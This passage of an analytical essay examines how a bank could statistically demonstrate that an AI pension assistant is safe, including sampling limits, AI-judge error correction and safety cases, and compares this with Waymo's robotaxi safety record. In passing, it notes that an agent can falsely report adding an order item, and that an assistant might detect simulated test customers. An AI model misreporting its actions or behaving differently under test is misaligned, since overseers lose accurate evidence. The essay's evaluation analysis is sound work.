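The bank therefore has to count bad answers instead of bad retirement outcomes, and that count depends on how it defines a bad answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions, each broader than the last. For the bank, a narrow definition would cover only answers that leave out the tax, and a broad one would add vague answers and needless refusals. Below, a "harmful" conversation is one in which a knowledgeable reader would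 judge the answer likely to hurt the customer.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the bank picks *n* conversations at random, people read them all, and none is harmful. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can rule out any value of *p* that would make its clean sample very unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

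$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is known as the "rule of three". If a sample of 3,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the harmful rate could still be up to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 of the million conversations the assistant holds each month. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise points out that a released model often answers far more queries than its testers tried before release, so they can miss failures even when their queries are realistic.

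One harmful conversation in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. The rule also assumes that readers notice every harmful conversation. If they notice only four in five and find none in the sample, the limit is 0.125 per cent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a supervisor initially considers failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent equally likely. After 3,000 clean conversations, the supervisor should still give the higher rate an 18 per cent chance. If approving the worse system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, Kaur's method requires about 9,200 clean conversations before approval. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each mistake would be before the statistics can show how much testing is enough.

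### Fifty groups of customers

The Duty also requires the bank to identify whether any group of customers gets different outcomes from another. Suppose the bank divides its customers by age, health, confidence with money and so on into 50 groups of equal size, and its sample includes 60 conversations from each. For each group, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/60, or about 5 per cent.

Each group has 20,000 conversations a month, and 5 per cent of that is 1,000. All 1,000 harmful conversations that the overall limit allows could therefore involve recently widowed customers, and a sample of 60 conversations from that group would miss them all about one time in 20. The bank has 50 groups, and the sample from any of them could miss harm in this way. To be 95 per cent confident about all the groups at once, the bank has to accept a limit of about 11 per cent for each.

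To bring the limit for every group down to 0.1 per cent, the bank would have to read 150,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 80 people a month, compared with fewer than two people for the original 3,000. A small firm doesn't have enough customers to do this. One firm told the FCA that low numbers made it hard to separate vulnerable customers by the cause of their vulnerability. A statistician could narrow the limits by assuming that similar groups have similar error rates, but the bank is looking for a group whose error rate differs from those of similar groups.

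### What a model update does to the evidence

The 3,000 clean conversations are evidence only about the model that produced them. If the bank reads 100 conversations a day and its developer replaces the model overnight, the limit after the first clean day is about 3 per cent, or 1,000 harmful conversations a day. It returns to 0.1 per cent after a month of clean days, but by then customers have had a million conversations with the new model. At the pace of releases that Mills counted, a bank that always moved to the newest model would hardly ever get back to 0.1 per cent.

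The bank can do better by giving the new model to a tenth of its customers first. That model would hold about 3,300 conversations a day, so 35 people could read almost all of them on the first day. The bank could also replay old conversations through the new model and read only the answers whose content had changed. Replaying works well for a customer's first question but less well for later ones, because a different answer would have changed what she said next.

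### Automated review

The bank will want a second AI model to read all million conversations. Suppose 1 per cent of them are harmful, and the model catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

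The reviewer flags 5.85 per cent of conversations, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct. False flags matter even more when harm is rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its policies. They calculate that if 0.1 per cent of content breaks a policy and the AI labeller wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half of its detections are false.

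A formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen correction, recovers the true rate. If *m* is the share that the reviewer flags, *r* the share of harmful conversations it catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

The weakness is that the bank can only estimate *r* and *f*, using conversations that people have also judged. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the reviewer flagged 50. The true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.7 to 6.3 per cent. The low end gives a harmful rate of about 2.5 per cent, and the high end gives a rate below zero. So even after the reviewer has read a million conversations, the bank can't tell whether about 25,000 of them were harmful or almost none.

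*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty and shows that, once the AI reviewer has read enough material, the remaining error comes entirely from the human-checked set. To measure the 1 per cent rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the bank would need people to check about 250,000 harmless conversations. Without the AI reviewer, people could get the same precision by reading about 38,000 conversations chosen at random.

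Human-checked sets can be small in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and estimated its error rates from 164 pairs. The model wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 per cent. That precision may be good enough for counting something common, but it would be useless for a harm that affects one customer in 100. The study also had to assume that the error rates stayed the same across 65,704 pairs.

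That assumption is risky after a model update. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same AI reviewer can be much better at judging one model's answers than another's. In one test on biology questions, correcting two models' scores with shared error rates ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Suppose the bank's new model makes subtler mistakes, so the reviewer now catches 60 per cent of them instead of 90, while the harmful rate rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent. The reviewer then flags 5.77 per cent of conversations. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a harmful rate of 0.9 per cent, so the bank would report an improvement although its assistant had become worse.

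The correction can also fail completely. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 conversations, its automated quality gate flagged none, while human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A gate that never flags anything gives zero for *m*, *r* and *f*, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The AI judge had noted many of the problems, but the company had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The judge was weakest at faults that depended on several messages, such as a customer mentioning a dairy allergy and then confirming an order with milk in it. A pension customer might likewise mention her means-tested benefits early and ask to take out cash ten minutes later.

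### Complaints in place of outcomes

Complaints are easier to count than harmful conversations, but harmed customers complain only if they notice the harm and bother to report it. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are harmful, a tenth of the people affected notice, and a fifth of those complain. The bank receives 200 complaints per million conversations. An update then makes the assistant sound more confident and charming. The harmful rate rises by half, to 1.5 per cent, but only a twentieth of the people affected notice. If a fifth of those still complain, complaints fall by a quarter, to 150 per million.

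This problem gets worse when the bank uses complaints as a target. If it tries ten versions of the assistant and launches the one with the fewest complaints, it may choose the version whose mistakes are hardest for customers to notice. Even if the complaint rate was a fair guide to harm before, it becomes a less reliable one when the bank uses it to choose between versions.

The British Steel members behaved as this arithmetic would predict. By 2021 many still had not complained, although the FCA had written to them several times and held local events. It found that some didn't know their advice had been unsuitable and others felt uncomfortable about complaining to their adviser. The ombudsman received just under 1,500 complaints before the compensation scheme began, while the FCA's estimate implies that about 3,500 people had received unsuitable advice. A customer misled in a private conversation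 with a chatbot lacks the public scandal that alerted those people. Dobi and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation on Pinterest between how much policy-breaking content people saw and the number of confirmed user reports.

Complaints still help firms find faults. A single complaint can reveal an omission that the bank then looks for in every transcript. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes exercises in which firms examine their past conduct and compensate customers who haven't complained. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* praises a small firm with few complaints for also studying ombudsman decisions and industry news.

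### One customer and the average

Suppose the bank has excellent evidence that 99.9 per cent of its assistant's conversations are harmless, and the woman who wasn't told about the tax complains. The bank can't answer her complaint with that figure, because the ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable in her case. The figure might help the ombudsman guess what happened if there were no transcript, but there is one, and it shows that the assistant didn't mention the tax. In 2026 the FCA sought views on updating the fair and reasonable test, partly to make decisions more predictable, but the updated test would still apply to individual complaints.

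The Duty mostly applies to products as a whole rather than to individual customers. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2022), firms need not review a product separately for each customer. This makes sense for a savings account with the same terms for everyone. It is harder to apply to an assistant that writes different guidance for each person, because a review of the whole product then averages over a million different pieces of guidance. The bank could pass a review of its product and lose the woman's complaint, and both decisions could be right.

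Averages can also hide people whom the assistant has made worse off. Suppose 80 per cent of customers make a sound decision with the assistant and 70 per cent would have made one without it. The assistant may have helped 10 per cent and hurt nobody, or it may have helped 30 per cent and led another 20 per cent, who would have decided well alone, into a bad decision. The percentages are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the bank would need to see the same customers make the same decision both with and without the assistant.

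### What each remedy can prove

A randomised comparison comes closest to supplying the missing figure. The bank could randomly assign half its customers to the assistant and half to its older question-and-answer tool. The two groups would be alike on average, so a difference in their results would show the assistant's average effect. The bank could not fairly withhold the tax warning from anyone, but it could compare two versions that it believed were equally safe.

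Testers need large trials to detect rare harms. Suppose one version of an assistant gives harmful answers in 1 per cent of conversations and another in 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's calculation, testers need about 3,700 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were ten times lower, they would need about 37,000 with each by the same formula. The bank has enough customers for that, but reading 74,000 transcripts would be very expensive, so it should choose results that software can record, such as whether the customer withdrew the whole pension in one tax year. It could also ask customers a week later how much tax they expected to pay. Medical trials use early measures like these in place of outcomes that take too long to observe, but the measures are valid only if they predict the later outcome for the same kind of patient. It is plausible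 but unproven that understanding the tax at 58 predicts a better income at 75.

Stratified sampling gets much more information from each hour of reading, though it can't show cause and effect. The bank divides conversations into groups, or strata, reads more from the risky ones and then weights the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its true size. Pinterest does something similar, using software's risk scores to choose which content to review but not to decide whether it broke the policy. An imperfect AI reviewer is well suited to helping choose which conversations people read. If the bank's readers took about 1,200 of their 3,000 conversations from those the reviewer flagged and the rest from those it didn't, they would measure the 1 per cent rate as precisely as if they had read 11,000 at random. The reviewer's mistakes would make the estimate less precise but not biased,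 because people would judge every conversation in the sample. The bank can also sample widowed customers more heavily, but its estimates for everyone else would then be less precise.

Simulated customers partly solve the problem of the missing comparison, because the bank can give the same invented widow two different answers and calculate her pension under each. It can also create 3,000 versions of her, whereas it may have only a few dozen real customers in her position. But the usefulness of the results depends on how well the simulation matches real people. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Those sets consist of deliberate attacks, so they should differ from everyday use, but the result shows how narrow an invented set can be.

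Invented conversations also tend to come in families written from the same template. If 3,000 conversations come from 120 templates, and answers within a family are only mildly alike (a correlation of 0.1), they are about as informative as 880 independent ones. The limit after a clean test is then about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.1. Kaur suggests checking the test by running it on a model known to have the fault. If simulated customers fail to expose an assistant that the bank has deliberately built to leave out the tax, their clean result for the real assistant is no evidence that it is free of the fault. A firm in the FCA's monitoring review did something similar. It tried an AI tool for testing communications on a handful that people had already tested, and reported that the results largely matched. None of this helps if the assistant can detect that the customers are simulated.

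Action logs are better evidence about a single customer than about a million. A log can show that the assistant started a transfer at 14:02, which instruction it relied on and what information it had. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* warns that a user may struggle to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund, and a log gives her something specific to dispute. Logs also reveal faults that don't appear in the conversation. The human readers in Zhang and colleagues' study examined the agent's use of its software tools as well as its messages, since an agent can say it has added an item to the basket when it hasn't. But a log can't record what the customer would have done otherwise.

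Limits on delegated authority work without any estimate of the error rate. If the payment system rejects every transfer above £500 that the customer hasn't approved, an engineer can prove from the code that no single unapproved transfer will exceed £500, whatever the model does. If the assistant starts 100,000 such payments a month and 0.1 per cent go wrong, customers lose at most £50,000 a month. If the average payment were £40,000, the same error rate would put £4 million at risk. The bank also needs a limit on the total value of unapproved transfers, because otherwise the assistant could make 100 payments of £499.

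The limit on payments has to be enforced outside the model. In the food-ordering study, the agent could at first place orders without a clear confirmation, and after the company tried to fix this, it sometimes failed to place orders that customers had clearly confirmed. Even an enforced limit won't ensure that the assistant mentions the tax.

The bank can put all this evidence together in a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. It might claim, for example, that fewer than one in 1,000 customers who ask about cashing in a pension get an answer that omits the tax. Its evidence is 3,000 clean conversations on that subject, chosen at random since the last model change, plus a trial in which its readers caught 95 per cent of the omissions the bank had planted. Setting the argument out this way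 lets the bank see that 3,000 conversations are slightly too few. Because its readers miss one omission in 20, it needs about 3,160 clean conversations.

A safety case adds no evidence of its own, so its main benefit is exposing such gaps. It can also make evidence look stronger than it is. For example, two tests graded by the same AI reviewer are not independent evidence, because both miss whatever the reviewer misses. Kaur proposes calculating the most that each piece of evidence could prove and rejecting any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds what the total supports, but doubts that this would work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with expert judgement. Publishing the basic figures would be a start. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

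### Proving reasonable care

The bank doesn't have to prove that every customer did well, because the Duty holds it to the standard of a prudent firm. Care is much easier to prove than good outcomes because it depends on what the bank knew and did at the time. The British Steel scheme assessed whether advice was suitable separately from whether the client lost money, so a reviewer could judge the advice from the file without knowing how the retirement would turn out. Unsuitable advice was still unsuitable if cheaper annuities meant the client lost nothing, and an adviser who gave suitable advice did nothing wrong even if the client's investments later collapsed.

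To prove care, the bank would show that it had identified the serious mistakes its assistant was likely to make, looked for them in enough real conversations, and acted on what it found. For the FCA, what is reasonable depends on the product and the customers, so an assistant that explains branch opening hours needs far less checking than one that discusses pensions.

The cost comparison from negligence law can help decide how much checking is enough. Suppose each transcript costs £5 to read and each harmful conversation costs a customer £5,000. If 0.03 per cent of conversations are harmful, 300 customers lose a total of £1.5 million every month. A sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful conversations 41 per cent of the time. A sample of 30,000 would almost always contain at least one, but would cost £135,000 more to read. Unless the bank had good reason to think such a fault very unlikely,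 it would struggle to defend the smaller sample. If each harmful conversation cost a customer only £50, the monthly loss would be £15,000 and the bank could easily defend the smaller sample.

A bank may prove that it took care even though its assistant leaves customers worse off than the tool it replaced. The bank could have read 30,000 transcripts and fixed every fault it found without comparing the assistant with the old tool. The FCA could penalise a bank for carelessness without such a comparison, but it would need one before telling the public that AI assistants are giving people better retirements.

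## Self-driving vehicles as a test of a broad standard

If a broad standard can govern any unpredictable machine, it should be able to govern a driverless car. Nobody can list in advance everything the car will do, just as the imaginary bank can't list every answer its pension assistant will give. But a car's serious mistakes tend to leave damage and witnesses, and American robotaxis now have a record of hundreds of millions of miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

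### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle to drive itself on British roads if it passes a "self-driving test". It must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines the last two terms without using numbers. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

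A Statement of Safety Principles will guide ministers when they apply the test. The Act requires them to write it with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The first standard already applies to human drivers, and anyone who drives less carefully than that commits an offence, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

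The statement is still a draft. The government published it with ten principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body, expects ministers to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027. The parliamentary news site Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework should follow by late 2027, with a yearly evaluation of how authorised fleets perform.

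The Act also sets out who is responsible for the car. A company with a good reputation and enough money must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle and for making sure it continues to pass the test. If the vehicle no longer passes, the government can order changes, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driving seat over how the car drives itself. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Like air accident investigators, specialist inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, and won't assign blame or liability.

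None of this has produced results yet. The crash figures come from American cities, where companies face a different mix of state permits, federal recalls and lawsuits. These figures can show whether a vehicle can be measured against the British standard, but not whether the standard makes companies more careful.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service and publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. The total had reached 271 million by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

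The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies must report automated vehicles' crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until 2025 they had to include minor scrapes that most human drivers would not report. The researchers therefore read the reports of 977 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They discarded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving the automated vehicle, and judged only 22 per cent of the rest to be reportable or possibly reportable. That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

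| Type of crash | Period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Injury (IIHS) | 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Injury (Waymo) | To March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | To March 2026 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |

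The last two intervals are rough calculations from the crash counts Waymo published for its first 220.6 million miles, and they treat the human rate as exact. The bottom row is based on only three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 50, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The human injury rate in Waymo's comparison is more than two and a half times the rate in the IIHS study. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the busier districts where its cars work. It also counts more of its own minor injuries than the IIHS researchers did, so the two studies find almost the same reduction in injury crashes. Comparing Waymo's higher rate for its own cars with the IIHS study's lower rate for humans is unfair to Waymo, but it still gives 52 per cent fewer injury crashes.

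### Objections to the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that human drivers set far too low a bar for safety. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe", but they think it is the right comparison for anyone asking how robotaxis change today's roads.

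This objection matters a great deal in Britain, because Parliament's first aim uses the careful driver as its benchmark and its second uses something closer to the average driver. Waymo's overall crash rate is 32 per cent of the human average. That easily beats careful and competent drivers if they crash half as often as average ones, but not if they crash only a quarter as often. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth, because police records don't show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo gives this as its reason for not using such drivers as the benchmark for its published rates. So even Waymo, the best-measured system in this field, still can't be compared directly with the Act's careful and competent driver.

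Crash rates also don't measure fault, which matters to a standard about careful driving. The IIHS researchers thought the Waymo was the main contributor in five of its 64 crashes and possibly in another five. In 28 of the 64, it was standing still. A court judging the driving case by case would probably find far fewer failures of care than the crash rate suggests, though it might also find careless driving that didn't cause a crash.

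The objection that Waymo's cars are safer because they are new has a better answer. Newer cars are safer whoever drives them, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that allowed for this. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found 92 per cent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than against people driving the latest cars.

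Empty cars are a more serious complication. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which is a benefit because there were fewer people to hurt, but empty robotaxis also add traffic. At 32 per cent of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the total number of crashes rose.

The results also can't be generalised to other places or companies. The IIHS study left out motorways and had too little data from Austin to show any difference from human drivers. Cruise, a rival that closed its robotaxi service, had 41 reportable or possibly reportable driverless crashes in the same data. Nobody can convert that count into a comparable crash rate, because American law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage.

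### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need

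$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent, they would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace it passed 275 million in July. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo had done nothing wrong, but the death counts in a comparison that ignores fault, and raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

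The IIHS study found no deaths, but this is weak evidence for the same reason. Human drivers on comparable streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average human drivers would also have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes almost entirely from the number of Waymo crashes, and counting more human miles barely reduces it. Dow's worry that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year is therefore misplaced. Injury crashes are common enough to compare the two rates quickly. At its rate up to March, Waymo would have about 35 injury crashes in 50 million miles, against about 195 for average drivers. If a software update doubled Waymo's rate, the change would show within three months.

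### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus that was signalling drivers to stop, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Austin's school district then reported 19 similar cases in Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these cases happened after Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates.

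Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a fix by 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district had asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused because it believed the fix was good enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

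One of these happened on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes it in detail. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

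On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

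Over the same period Waymo's crash record in Austin was excellent. By the end of March its cars had driven 15.8 million miles there without a crash that caused serious injury. Both records can be accurate, because a car that passes a bus without hitting a child doesn't add to any crash count, so a regulator who looked only at the averages would have seen no problem.

The violations were detected because the buses carry cameras and the law is specific enough for anyone to check against the video. But the video doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and nobody has published how many stopped buses either group encountered. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 2.4 per cent if its vehicles encountered 1,000 stopped buses there, but only 0.24 per cent if they encountered 10,000.

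Britain has no such law about school buses, but its Act would treat a similar pattern sensibly. The Act requires a vehicle to be able to travel legally as well as safely, so a company couldn't answer repeated infractions just by pointing to its low crash rate. Ministers would still have to decide what rate of infractions is "acceptably low", and they would need to know how often the cars had faced the situation.

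### Driving compared with advice

| Feature | Waymo's cars | The bank's pension assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Crashes and injuries | Bad answers, if a reader recognises them |
| Time until harm appears | Usually seconds | Often years |
| Human baseline | Billions of miles in public records | None for everyday pension questions |
| Compulsory reporting | Crashes, but not miles driven | Complaints, but not errors nobody noticed |
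| Responsible company | One builds the software and runs the service | The bank answers for another company's model |

More work could close some of these gaps. The bank could put a few thousand real customer questions to qualified human advisers, then have other experts grade the advisers' answers and the software's without knowing which were which. That would give a baseline for answer quality. The baseline should also include what customers would do with no help, since most of them don't pay for advice.

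The FCA could also require reports. The American experience suggests that it should ask for the number of conversations as well as the number of errors, or it will get figures like Cruise's. Parliament could make one company responsible for an AI adviser throughout its life, as it has for cars. The bank already answers to the FCA, but it can't repair a model it only rents. Waymo could change its own software in every car, although its first attempt didn't work.

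The first two gaps are much harder to close. Someone hit by a car knows it at once, as do bystanders, but the pension customer may never find out that the answer she received was a bad one. The bank's case also has no equivalent of the school district, an outsider with its own cameras and a strong interest in complaining. Better reporting rules can't fully make up for this, because the bank can report only the errors it has recognised.

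These differences matter most for the broadest part of the duty. Regulators can tell within months whether a fleet of self-driving cars is hurting fewer people than human drivers would. They have no comparable way to learn whether an assistant is improving people's retirements. However, a stranger can check a transcript for a missing tax warning as easily as a video for a school bus's extended stop arm.
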